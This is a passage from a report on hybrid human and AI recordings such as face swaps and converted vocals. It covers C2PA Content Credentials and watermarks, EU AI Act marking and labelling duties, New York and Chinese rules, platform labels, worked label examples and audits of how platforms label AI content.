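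Satire is the hardest case, because politicians rarely agree to be mocked. A provider that requires consent gives them a veto that the law in many countries doesn't. Synthesia permits respectful satire that impersonates celebrities, but only with its Studio and Personal avatars. Since it also requires consent from the person an avatar depicts, this appears to let a comedian's own avatar impersonate a president but not to let the comedian wear the president's face, which many satirists would find too restrictive.

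It seems better to base the level of checking on what the user is making. Anyone building a reusable copy of a private person's face or voice should have to show that the person agreed, with a live match where possible and documents where not. A provider could allow a single labelled sketch of a public figure without consent if it knew who the user was and the sketch was not an advertisement, a sexual image or an imitation of an official announcement. The provider would still have to judge what counts as satire, and a company worried about lawsuits will probably refuse more than the law requires.

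## Recording the mixture in provenance data

Consent agreements and saved prompts stay in a producer's files, where the audience can't see them. Content Credentials put some of that history into the recording itself. They are signed records of how people and software made a file, based on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), a toolmaker can mark each step separately, so one file can record both a human original and a later AI edit. That suits hybrid recordings much better than a single "made with AI" tag. The records are much less useful for finding out who the performer was or whether the person imitated agreed.

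### What a manifest contains

Each of these records is called a manifest. In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a manifest consists mainly of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the make of camera or the changes an editor made. The software that writes the manifest lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can then use a program called a validator to check whether somebody has altered the claim or the assertions since.

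One assertion has to tie the manifest to its file. This assertion contains a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's data and that changes if the data change. If someone copied the manifest from a genuine news clip to a fake one, the hash would not match and the check would fail.

The most useful assertions for a hybrid recording are actions and ingredients. Actions are the steps that people or software took, in order. The list has to begin with "created" for something new or "opened" for an existing file about to be edited. Ingredients are the other files involved. A parent ingredient is the file the new one derives from, a component is a part placed in it, and an input is material fed to a process such as an AI model.

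An ingredient can have its own manifest. A camera can sign the original footage, a face swapper can sign the altered version and an editing program can sign the final cut, so a reader can follow the chain back to the camera.

### A face-swapped scene

C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) gives toolmakers guidance on recording AI edits. Its examples cover nearly all the parts of a manifest for a face swap, though it doesn't set out a complete one. Suppose a studio films a double and puts a star's face on them for 14.5 seconds. The manifest would have these entries, in which the digital source type field classifies a step as captured, edited by a person or generated by AI.

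| Entry | Content | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Parent ingredient | The double's footage, with the camera's manifest if there is one | The scene began as another recording |
| "Opened" action | A link to that footage | This file is an altered version of it |
| "Edited" action for the swap | The date, the face swapper's name and version, and the source type compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI changed existing footage |
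| Region of the swap | Seconds 32.5 to 47.0, and a rectangle with 30 per cent of the frame's width and 45 per cent of its height | When and where the face changed |
| Input ingredient | The star's reference picture | What the software used to make the new face |
| "Edited" action for retouching | The date, the editing program and the source type humanEdits | A person worked on the result afterwards |

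The times and the rectangle come from C2PA's example of a face replacement. The rectangle covers 13.5 per cent of the picture, so the record doesn't mark the double's body or the set as AI-made. A video player could draw a box around the face for those seconds. A fixed rectangle works badly if the double walks across the room, but the studio can list several regions, each with its own times, or identify the subject's face as an item. If a tool can't determine which part it changed, it may leave the region out, and a reader then has to treat the extent of the change as unknown.

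Many cameras don't write manifests. The studio can still list the footage as the parent and add a source type to that entry, but the reader must then rely on the studio's claim that a camera recorded it. If the footage has its own manifest, adding a source type makes the entry fail validation, so the studio can't use that field to override the camera's record.

Only the input entry points to the person imitated. It can be a title and short description, without the picture. For a model trained on thousands of pictures, such as the one Chris Umé built of Tom Cruise, the standard also allows a hash of the whole collection. Someone with the same files could then confirm that Umé used them.

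The specification has an optional field for stating whether the list of actions is complete, and C2PA recommends that toolmakers fill it in. Without it, a reader can't tell from a manifest that lists only a face swap whether someone also changed the voice.

### A converted vocal

A converted vocal needs the same entries, but with a time range and a track instead of the rectangle. The singer's take is the parent, the conversion is the edit, and the samples of the person imitated are inputs. C2PA's audio example marks the vocal phrase from 68 to 72 seconds as replaced by AI. Since most music has several tracks, the white paper also suggests identifying the track that changed.

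For Randy Travis's "Where That Came From", the region would be the whole lead vocal, the parent would be James DuPré's take, and the inputs would be the 42 vocal tracks used to train the software. The producer would then add the converted vocal to the mix as a component, and the finished song's manifest would lead back to DuPré's recording.

Such a record would have settled part of the argument over "I Run". If Suno had signed its output with Harrison Walker's take as the parent and his prompt as an input, nobody would need the files he later released to establish that he sang, and the prompt would show whether he typed Jorja Smith's name. The record wouldn't show whether her songs were in Suno's training data unless Suno also listed that data, which the standard allows but doesn't require. Walker could also reasonably have objected to publishing his prompt. C2PA warns that prompts may contain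 personal information and advises toolmakers to get the writer's consent before embedding them.

### How the source type changes the story

The provenance record of a hybrid recording could plausibly use any of four source types, and these would give very different impressions of the Tom Cruise golf clip if applied to it as a whole.

| Source type | Meaning in the white paper | What a reader would conclude about the golf clip |
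|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made all of it, without existing media as a main input | Nobody swung a golf club |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI augmented, corrected or enhanced it | Somebody filmed a real scene and AI changed it |
| compositeSynthetic | It mixes several elements, at least one from generative AI | Some part is synthetic, perhaps only the background |
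| humanEdits | A person made the content or the change | No AI was involved |

The value compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia fits best because the clip started with Miles Fisher in front of a camera. The value trainedAlgorithmicMedia would omit Fisher's performance. The value humanEdits is right for the retouching Umé did by hand, but on its own it would not disclose the AI-made face.

C2PA's examples are inconsistent on this point. When the white paper shows AI replacing part of a picture or a few paragraphs of a document, the edit has the composite type. But its general example of an existing file modified by AI uses trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which doesn't match the paper's definition. This is possibly because the field on an action describes only the new material, and a new face comes entirely from a model. On that reading, the "opened" action and the parent ingredient still show that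 a recording came first, but an app that displays only a one-line summary would leave that out. The paper is non-binding guidance, so two face swappers could follow different examples and describe the same kind of edit differently. The composite type is safer because it shows that the file is a mixture even when the other entries aren't displayed.

Even the composite type is broad. The white paper uses it for removing a tree from a photograph, and it would also apply to giving a man Tom Cruise's face. The specification's standard actions include cropping, dubbing and translation, but none specifically for replacing one person's identity with another's. Software companies can define their own actions, though other companies' tools may not recognize them. A shared action for identity transfer would probably help readers more than another source type, since they mostly want to know whose face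 or voice changed.

### The AI-disclosure assertion

The current version of the standard, 2.4, also has an AI-disclosure assertion, which must include the type of model and may include its name, an identifier, a scientific field and a level of human oversight. Toolmakers attach the assertion to a particular action or ingredient, so a studio can link it to the face swap without implying that the same model made the whole scene.

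The oversight field fits hybrid recordings badly, though it seems the natural place to record a human contribution. Google's (2026) code for handling the assertion lists three values: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. None of these describes Fisher's part in the golf clip, because he didn't write a prompt and did far more than approve the output. "Human-validated" is the closest, because Umé checked and corrected the result, but it would apply equally to a text-to-speech clone that somebody listened to once before publishing.

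The field describes how closely people supervised the software, which has little to do with whether they had permission. A fraudster who uses someone else's face on a video call supervises the software constantly but has no permission. If the standard added a value for output driven by a human performance, readers could at least distinguish Fisher's contribution from a prompt.

### What the signature establishes about responsibility

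A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular set of statements. Under the current standard, the holder is normally a machine. The *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that since version 2.0, C2PA has focused on signatures from the application, service or device that made or changed the content. Version 2.0, from January 2024, also removed a field that linked actions to "actors" and took named people out of assertion metadata.

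The specification also separates "created" assertions, which the signing software makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which it collects from elsewhere and doesn't attest to. Face-swapping software can record as a created assertion that it changed a face at 32.5 seconds, but information about who the double was or whether the star signed a licence would have to come from elsewhere.

| Question | Where the answer could go | Who vouches for it |
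|---|---|---|
| Which software changed the face? | The swap action | The software that signed |
| Who performed? | An identity assertion, if the performer signs one | The performer and whoever issued their credential |
| Whose face is it now? | The title or description of the input ingredient | Usually whoever typed it |
| Did the performer and the star consent? | No dedicated field | Nobody, unless they sign too |
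| Who decided to make the recording? | An identity assertion from the producer | The producer and whoever issued its credential |

C2PA's face-replacement example shows how easily provenance data can omit the person imitated. In its label, "AI Face Replacement — Speaker A", Speaker A is the person whose face was replaced. The example doesn't identify whose face was used instead, which is the first thing a viewer would ask.

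The signature is also less reliable than it looks. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and finds that validators don't have to check whether a signing certificate has been withdrawn, that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without detection, and that approved validators sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same file. It advises against relying on the system yet for journalism or legal evidence. The timestamp problem matters in disputes over who recorded something first. Until the standard fixes these weaknesses, a producer should treat the manifest as a convenient summary and keep the raw takes, licences and prompts separately.

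### Letting the performer and the star sign

C2PA recommends identifying people and organisations with an add-on called the identity assertion. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body, writes the rules for it. The first version of those rules, *Identity Assertion* (2024), describes how a person or organisation signs a chosen list of assertions in a manifest. The list must include the file's hash, so nobody can move the signature to another recording. Readers should generally take the signature to mean that the signer authorised the work or took part in it.

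This could give a hybrid recording most of the names that C2PA's own assertions leave out. DuPré could sign the manifest on his original take, the producer could sign the conversion, and Travis could sign the finished song. Travis's signature would be better evidence of approval than a general licence, because it would apply to one specific file, including every word in it.

The assertion, however, has no built-in way to express consent. The 2024 version suggests roles for creators, contributors, editors, producers, publishers, sponsors and translators, but none for the person imitated. A signer can add a role such as "person depicted", but other software may not be able to interpret it. The person named also doesn't have to control the signing key. That would help Travis, who might need somebody to sign on his behalf, but readers would have to trust whoever signed.

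The newest version also drops a feature that would have suited hybrid recordings. The 2024 version let a signer list the other people they expected to sign, and validators could report anyone missing. A performer could have used this to show that they expected the star to sign too. The group approved version 1.3 in August 2026, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026) reports that the main change was removing this feature, which no known product used. A producer can still ask both people to sign, but a reader who sees only the performer's signature can't tell from the file that another should be there.

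A signature is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for Content Credentials, a third party called an identity claims aggregator can check someone's social media accounts or identity documents and tie the results to a single file. Anyone can also issue a credential to themselves, including a fraudster claiming to be Tom Cruise. The initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* notes that the software therefore treats aggregators as untrusted unless they are on an approved list.

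### The cost to privacy

A manifest that named the activists in the HBO documentary, or led back to the original footage of them, could undo the protection their false faces gave them. C2PA's example of a camera manifest also includes a thumbnail of the picture, and an entry for an ingredient can have one too, so a careless export could leave an activist's real face in the file's metadata.

The standard lets people redact many assertions, including thumbnails, when they make a new version of a file. The identity specification gives the example of a human rights organisation that removes a witness's name before publishing footage. The new manifest still records the removal and the type of information removed, so a reader can ask why.

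Actions are different, because they are the file's essential history and the specification forbids redacting them. The description of a face swap sits inside an action, so a producer who writes "face of" and the performer's real name there can't properly remove it later. It is better to use a neutral description such as "Speaker A" and put any name in a separate identity assertion. Film-makers with people to protect can also list the original footage without its manifest, giving only a source type. They lose the evidence that a camera recorded a real person, but the protection seems worth that loss.

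A private person who licensed their face for one advertisement may not want every copy to contain their name or reference photograph. Before recording, the producer should agree with that person and the performer on what the manifest will include.

### The EU's marking duty

C2PA's standard is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers to mark their output. Article 50(2) also requires them to make a detection tool available, so that people can check a file and understand the result. The European Commission's guidelines don't require C2PA's method or a full history of the file. A mark that shows only that AI generated or altered the content can be enough, if it is reliable and survives ordinary changes to the file.

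Providers have to mark content that mixes AI output with human material, such as an actor's performance, and in a video with sound they have to mark both the picture and the sound. They don't have to mark output from an assistive tool for standard editing, or from a system that doesn't substantially alter the user's input. Examples of exempt changes in the guidelines include noise reduction, small colour corrections and blurring a face. The guidelines list face replacement and realistic speech in a specific person's voice as changes that need a mark.

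Under the guidelines, blurring an activist's face needs no mark, but replacing it with another face does. This distinction is reasonable because viewers can see a blur but may not notice a replacement. Voice conversion is clearly covered when the result sounds like a particular star. It is less clear whether giving a performer an invented voice needs a mark, because that depends, case by case, on whether the change affects meaning, style or intent. I expect most such conversions to need marking, since they change at least the style.

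If a person with a disability uses a customised synthetic voice to communicate, the output needs no mark, because the software only transforms what that person wanted to say. This exemption would probably cover a stroke survivor who typed a message and had a clone of their old voice read it aloud. "Where That Came From" probably would not qualify, even though Travis lost his singing voice to a stroke, because the software transformed DuPré's singing for a commercial release.

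Only the final output of a film production needs a mark, not test versions that stay inside the production. Live output that nobody records may be exempt if marking isn't technically feasible and the people exposed to it know that it is artificial. The exemption wouldn't cover software used for a face-swapped scam call, because the victims don't know that the face is artificial.

The duty in Article 50(2) concerns how content was made, not who made it. Under the guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator when marking content, and should delete any other personal data once it is no longer needed for detection. A provider therefore can't cite the article as a reason to write the performer's name into every file. The producer and performer can still add names, but that is a separate choice. The same caution should apply to the prompts and reference pictures that C2PA's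 white paper suggests recording.

New generative systems have had to comply with the marking rule since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the AI Act gave providers of systems on the EU market before that date until 2 December 2026. Providers don't have to go back and mark output from before 2 August. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company.

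### Why metadata needs a watermark

A manifest is usually stored as metadata, which is easily lost. A screen recording doesn't copy it, and some software drops it when converting a file. The European Commission accepts metadata alone only in narrow, low-risk cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the vehicle. A company that sells face swaps or voice conversion will normally need a more durable method as well.

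An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound, too faint for people to notice, that can survive changes that strip out metadata. It holds much less information than a manifest, but it can contain a reference to one. In C2PA's design, the software adds the watermark, records it in the manifest and can store a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a copy of the clip loses its metadata, a tool can read the watermark and look up the stored manifest. A fingerprint, which software calculates from the content without adding anything to it, can serve the same purpose.

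The recovered manifest usually won't pass every check. Its hash is for the original file, and the copy has changed, so a mismatch is expected under the specification. A reader learns that the clip probably comes from a file with that history, but not whether anyone has edited it since.

If the performer's camera watermarked the original footage and the face swap changed only a small part of the frame, the camera's watermark might survive in the rest. A lookup could then return the manifest for the original footage, which records a genuine performance and no AI, and only the hash mismatch would indicate that the footage had been altered. To prevent this, face-swapping software should check for an existing watermark before it starts and add its own, linked to the new manifest, to the whole file.

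Until a common standard for reading watermarks emerges, the guidelines let providers use their own detectors, as long as these work with other providers' tools. Someone who receives an unlabelled clip may not know which company's software made it, so a shared detector would be much more useful than many private ones. A negative result would still prove little, because the clip could come from an older system or from a downloaded program such as DeepFaceLab, whose user can leave the mark out.

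## Choosing and placing the label

The AI Act also requires a label that people can see or hear, because few viewers will run a clip through a detection tool. The software provider adds the machine-readable mark, and the deployer adds the label. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission states that the mark cannot replace the label, because nobody should need a technical tool or an extra click to learn that a face or voice is artificial. A studio must therefore label a film that contains a face swap even if the manifest fully describes the swap.

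### Is it a deep fake?

The labelling duty covers deep fakes, but no other images, audio or video. It also covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The European Commission breaks the Act's definition of a deep fake into four criteria, and a recording must meet all of them to count as one.

- The content closely resembles its subject, though it doesn't have to be identical. The deployer should compare the distinctive features of the two.
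- The subject exists, or plausibly could. A realistic person whom the software invented counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.
- The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. A person's voice, behaviour and performances count as well as their face.
- The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to somebody in the audience that the deployer can reasonably foresee.

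Under the second criterion, a recording can need a label even if it does not imitate a particular person. A producer who gives an actor an invented face has no star to ask for a licence, but viewers still see a realistic person who was never there.

Most cases depend on the fourth criterion. Authenticity concerns where the content came from, including whether real people did what it shows, while truthfulness concerns whether its message is correct. The HBO documentary about LGBTQ+ activists in hiding is truthful but, in this sense, not authentic. The European Commission lists inauthentic representations of people in documentaries among the changes likely to mislead. A similar film made today would therefore probably need a label, though the label wouldn't have to identify anyone.

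A recording can need a label even if the deployer didn't mean to deceive anyone. When judging whether viewers would be fooled, the deployer has to consider children, older people and others who know little about AI if they are likely to see the recording, not just the average viewer. A company that shows a clip only to subscribers doesn't have to plan for strangers who receive a copy from someone else.

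Film audiences expect some artifice, so the definition usually doesn't cover AI-made backgrounds and ordinary special effects. It usually does cover digital replicas of living or dead actors, de-aging and simulated performances, even when AI simulated only part of the performance. Most hybrid recordings in films are therefore covered, because replacing an actor's voice changes something the audience cares about.

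A cloned voice for a fictional character in an audiobook, game or animation is not a deep fake if nobody is deceived about who is narrating. Epic could plausibly make this argument for the AI Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, since players heard a character and Epic had said how it made the voice. (The provider of a talking character has a separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.) The argument is weaker for the TikTok account that sounded like Kenjiro Tsuda, because its narrator told urban legends instead of playing a character.

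### Who has to label it, and from when

Professional deployers have to label deep fakes, but someone who makes one purely for fun does not. The duty covers deep fakes made since 2 August 2026, so the Tom Cruise golf clip and the original "I Run" are exempt. The European Commission encourages deployers to label older deep fakes too.

A deployer who ignores the duty faces the same maximum fines as a provider who fails to mark output. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, so a performer or the person imitated could report a missing label even if they have no other legal claim.

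### The lighter rules for art and satire

Deep fakes in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work still need a label, but the deployer can place it where it doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission's examples of such works include films with de-aged actors or replicas of dead actors, AI-made music that resembles an existing artist's style, and an altered picture that mocks a politician's decisions.

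The important word is "evidently". The ordinary rules apply if the audience might be unsure whether something is a joke or a news report. They also apply to works that are both informative and creative, because the informative side prevails. Content that is recognisably only commercial doesn't qualify, though an advertisement might if it is evidently a piece of fiction.

If Chris Umé and Miles Fisher made the golf clip today, they could call it creative, but viewers might not see that at once, so it would probably need an ordinary label. The account name @deeptomcruise would not be enough, since a child or somebody unfamiliar with the word "deepfake" could easily miss the hint.

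"I Run" would fit the lighter rules better, as a song is evidently a creative work. Haven would still have had to disclose the AI voice when people first heard it, but the release that listeners mistook for Jorja Smith's had no such disclosure. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there is still no detailed guidance on flexible disclosure for artistic works, so producers will have to use their judgement.

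### A label doesn't replace consent

The label shows the audience that a recording is artificial, but it doesn't give the producer a right to use anybody's face or voice. The European Commission wants authorities to ignore the label when they decide whether content is illegal under other laws. A sexual deep fake made without the person's consent is just as unlawful with an AI icon on it. Makers of works under the lighter rules still have to respect data protection, intellectual property and people's rights over their image and voice.

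A label can work against the producer. Labeling "I Run" an "AI version of Jorja Smith's voice" would have warned listeners, but it would also have been a written admission that Haven was using her identity. A producer who is uncomfortable writing an accurate label may not have the consent they need.

### The Code of Practice and its icons

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives deployers practical instructions. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code, which came out on 10 June, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Commission has confirmed with the AI Board that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though signing it is not conclusive proof. Authorities will check signatories mainly against the code, while non-signatories have to explain how their own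 methods meet the law.

The code comes with three free icons, each built around the letters "AI". Philip Lee, a law firm, sets out when to use them:

| Icon | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI GENERATED | AI made everything, with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from prompting | A fully generated video of a politician |
| AI MODIFIED | AI altered part of something that people had already made | A politician's face swapped into a real photograph |
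| AI | Any AI involvement, or when the deployer adds its own wording | A video labelled "voices generated with", followed by the icon |

AI MODIFIED suits a face swap or a converted vocal, because the performer's recording came first. A text-to-speech clone is harder to label, because AI GENERATED would be wrong if a person wrote the script, and AI MODIFIED suggests an original recording. The plain icon with the words "voice generated with AI" is better. The plain icon also suits performance-driven animation, where the software generates the whole picture but takes the movement from a performer. The wording could then be "movement by an actor, appearance generated with AI".

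The code therefore distinguishes wholly generated content from partly altered content, but it doesn't require deployers to do the same. Only the letters "AI" are mandatory on a visual label. The code encourages deployers to add "generated" or "modified" and to state what changed, such as a face. It is stricter about audio-only content, where the spoken disclaimer should, "where appropriate", also make clear whether AI generated or manipulated the recording.

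Two reasons help explain why the extra detail stayed optional. In a March draft, the European Commission (2026) acknowledged that an interactive label detailing what changed looked promising, but that not every deployer would have the technology. The second reason, which the trade publication PPC Land (2026) attributes to the law firm Bird & Bird, is that the word "generated" may imply that a work has no human author, which could weaken a copyright claim. That gives producers an incentive to choose "modified" whenever they can. "Modified" is usually accurate for a hybrid recording, but a producer who types a prompt and retouches one frame might be tempted to use it too.

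### When and where the label appears

People have to get the information no later than when they first see or hear the deep fake. It can't be in the terms of use or behind a menu. Under the code, an ordinary video label has to meet these conditions:

- It is in the picture itself, or in an overlay that looks to viewers as if it is.
- It is somewhere that captions and buttons don't cover, such as the top right corner.
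- It appears at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals.
- It stays up long enough for people to notice it without looking for it.

Repeating the label is meant to reach people who join a live stream late, and to keep the label in screenshots and clips taken from the video. The code also encourages deployers to keep the label up for as long as the deep fake lasts, and there is little reason not to in a short social media clip.

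Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, in the language of the recording or in English. Longer recordings need reminders, and if the device has a screen, the label should appear there too. A video with a spoken disclaimer still needs a visible label.

Under the lighter rules, the label can be beside the video or in the description, as long as people see it without clicking. A cinema can put it on the ticket or at the entrance, and a record company can print it on the packaging. The code mentions opening and end credits among the possible places, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, guidelines and code, concludes that end credits alone are not enough. That must be right, because the audience has watched the film by then.

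### Rules outside the AI Act

New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" since 9 June 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in any state, and notes that the duty applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone. The duty applies only if the advertiser actually knows that the performer is synthetic. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* puts the penalty at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, far below the EU's maximum.

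The law leaves out most of the recordings this report covers. Brooks, a lawyer at Roth Jackson, summarises a synthetic performer as an AI-made person "who is not a real identifiable actor". A star's face on a double's body falls outside this definition because viewers can identify the star. If the same advertiser gave the double an invented face, the law would probably apply. The exclusion makes more sense alongside New York's Civil Rights Law, which already requires written consent before an advertiser uses a living person's likeness. The new law deals with invented people, who can't object. It also exempts advertisements for films, television programmes and other expressive works, as the law firm MSK explains.

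China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are much broader. They cover face replacement and voice imitation, and require hidden metadata as well as visible or audible labels. A companion technical standard specifies "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "generated" or "synthesised". An audio label can be spoken, or it can be a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. People who post such content must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata and label content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. A user can ask the provider for a file without a visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it.

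Platforms also have their own rules, which change often, so a producer should check them on the day of posting. A rule YouTube introduced in March 2024 asks creators to declare realistic content that AI or other software has substantially altered, including a swapped face or a clone of somebody else's voice. Viewers then see a notice that sound or visuals were "significantly edited or digitally generated". In YouTube's original design, the notice usually appeared in the expanded description, and on the player itself only for sensitive subjects such as elections and health.

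In the EU, a deployer can rely on a large platform's labelling tool only if the resulting label is clear and distinguishable. A notice that viewers have to open the description to find would not meet that standard. The safe course is to use the platform's tool and also put a label in the video.

TikTok's rules also list face swaps and voice cloning as edits that need a label. The label is easier to see than YouTube's original notice, but it usually says "AI-generated", which does not mention the performer.

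Spotify said in September 2025 that it would start showing AI disclosures in song credits, using a format from DDEX, a music industry data standards body. The format lists AI use in vocals, instruments and post-production separately. A record company could mark the vocal on "Where That Came From" as AI and still credit James DuPré as a singer, which would be close to accurate. Record companies and distributors have to supply the information, and listeners have to open the credits to see it.

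| Rules | Wording | Can it express a human vocal with an AI voice? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | "AI", with optional detail | Yes, if the deployer adds the detail |
| New York | Notice of a synthetic performer | No |
| China | "AI", with "generated" or "synthesised" | Partly; "synthesised" is closer, but the singer is missing |
| YouTube | "Significantly edited or digitally generated" | Partly; it doesn't separate the two |
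| TikTok | "AI-generated" | No |
| Spotify | AI vocals, next to the song's other credits | Nearly, if the singer has a credit |

### A film with a converted voice

The people in these three examples are invented. Suppose a film tells the life of Marian Vale, a singer who has died. Lena Ortiz plays her and sings every song, and software converts the vocals into Vale's voice with the consent of Vale's family.

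The film contains a digital replica of a dead performer's voice, so it is a deep fake even though everyone can see that an actress is playing the part. The production company is the deployer. A film drama is evidently fictional, so the company can use the lighter rules and doesn't need an icon on screen during the songs. A card before the opening scene would do:

> **AI MODIFIED.** Lena Ortiz sings the songs in this film. AI changed her singing voice to sound like Marian Vale's, with the permission of Vale's family.

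The same words should go on the streaming page and the cinema's booking page. The end credits can also list the conversion company and the recordings it used. Songs released separately each need their own label next to the track, because listeners may never have seen the film. A spoken disclaimer before every song would be hard to reconcile with a rule against spoiling the work.

### A sponsored clip

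A drinks company pays for a 20-second clip in which the footballer Dani Roca appears to open a can and smile. An actor performed the scene, and the company's marketing team used software to add Roca's face. Roca signed a licence.

The European Commission gives an AI-made celebrity in an advertisement as an example of a deep fake, and a plain product clip can't use the lighter rules. The company chose the software and the face, so it has to label the result. Roca's consent makes no difference to this, because viewers would still believe that he had filmed it. The words "AI MODIFIED: FACE" should stay in the top right corner for all 20 seconds, and this text should appear on screen at the start and in the caption:

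> **AI MODIFIED. Advertisement.** An actor performed this scene. AI replaced his face with Dani Roca's. Roca gave permission but did not take part in filming.

The company may be most reluctant to include the last sentence, but without it, viewers could take "gave permission" to mean that Roca had at least tried the drink. If he has, the company can say so separately. The label includes "Advertisement" because consumer law may require people to know that a clip is paid for, which an AI label doesn't tell them. New York's law would not require a synthetic performer notice, since Roca is identifiable.

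### A political parody

The comedian Sam Holt writes a sketch in which a government minister apologises to a pothole. He performs it himself, using software to take on the minister's face and voice without the minister's consent, and posts it on a channel that earns him regular advertising income.

The income makes Holt a professional deployer. Holt should treat the clip as a deep fake, because an apology at a realistic podium could fool somebody, at least for the first few seconds. If the minister grew wings halfway through, it might not be one. The lighter rules apply if the joke is evident from the start. If the sketch begins as a convincing press conference about a real policy, it may be too ambiguous for them, and the ordinary rules are safer.

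> **AI MODIFIED. Parody.** Sam Holt wrote and performed this sketch. AI gave him the minister's face and voice. The minister did not say or approve this.

Holt could put the full text beside the video, but he would be wise to keep "AI MODIFIED: PARODY" in the picture throughout, because a political clip is likely to be shared without its description, and the people who see the copy won't know his channel. Satirists may reasonably object that a permanent caption weakens the joke, but a small corner label seems worth that drawback. The label doesn't settle whether national law lets Holt use the minister's face, though clearly stating that the minister had no part in the video should help him more than it hurts.

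### How much should a label tell people?

The case for a short, uniform label is that people can learn it once and recognise it in any language. It fits on a phone screen, and producers can't use its wording to play down the AI. Longer labels may also do worse with audiences. PPC Land cites research in which detailed disclosures that included the names of tools earned less trust from readers than brief ones.

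But a label that says only "AI" doesn't distinguish Ortiz's singing from a song that nobody sang. It can also credit AI with human work, which some producers may want. The makers of a 2024 comedy special in George Carlin's voice, for example, overstated what AI had done. Vague labels affect performers most, because the AI-made face or voice already hides their contribution and the label then leaves it out.

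Naming the altered element takes little effort. The three-word label "AI MODIFIED: VOICE" is enough for listeners to know which part to doubt. The code should have required this for deep fakes of real people, at least where the deployer writes the label by hand and needs no special technology.

The performer's name belongs in the credits or description by default, not in the main label. A viewer deciding whether a minister really apologised needs to know that somebody else was speaking, but not necessarily who. Some performers need anonymity, and others may have agreed to it for a fee. The name should appear in the main label when the performance is a large part of the appeal, as in the film about Vale.

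None of the standard labels described here has a place to show whether the imitated person gave permission, although this is often what viewers most want to know about a celebrity in an advertisement. A producer can add the words "with permission". Because the phrase will make people trust the recording more, a producer should use it only when a signed agreement covers that particular recording.

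## Checking whether the disclosure reaches and informs the audience

A platform may remove an accurate label or hide it behind a click, and people who see the label may still believe the recording. A producer can upload a trial copy to check whether the label stays visible, and question a few viewers to find out what they believe. Published tests give an idea of what to expect, though few used hybrid recordings.

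### What platforms keep and show

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that it had Content Credentials. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and people had to open the video's description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

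One clip can't show how often platforms label AI content, but larger audits also found many gaps in labelling. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in the autumn of 2025. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms on 21 September 2026 and checked for labels a day later.

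| Audit | Test files | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | 1 of 8 uploads |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Images and videos | 169 of 516 posts |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | 67 per cent on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half on YouTube, a third on TikTok, and 15 of 105 images on Instagram |
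| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 images and videos | 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube |

Labelling has probably improved, although the audits used different files and tools. In the latest audit, the platforms still failed to label 23 of 59 uploads, though most of the files had machine-readable marks that the platforms could have read. TikTok labelled neither of the files made with OpenAI's tools. The labels that platforms do add may also be hard to find. Among the AI-labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected separately, only 60 per cent of Instagram's labels and 82 per cent of YouTube's were visible without opening the description.

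The results were worse for posts made by other people. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "flood" and "war", and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. People who want to deceive can remove the marks or choose software that adds none, so a trial upload of a file with its marks intact shows roughly the best a platform can do. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) sensibly concludes that a missing label is no reason to think a post is free of AI.

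The uploaded test files were all entirely synthetic. A hybrid recording made with a downloaded face swapper may do worse, because it may have no mark to detect. Rijsbosch and colleagues also judged the 400 posts mainly by their pictures, so they could have missed genuine footage with a converted voice.

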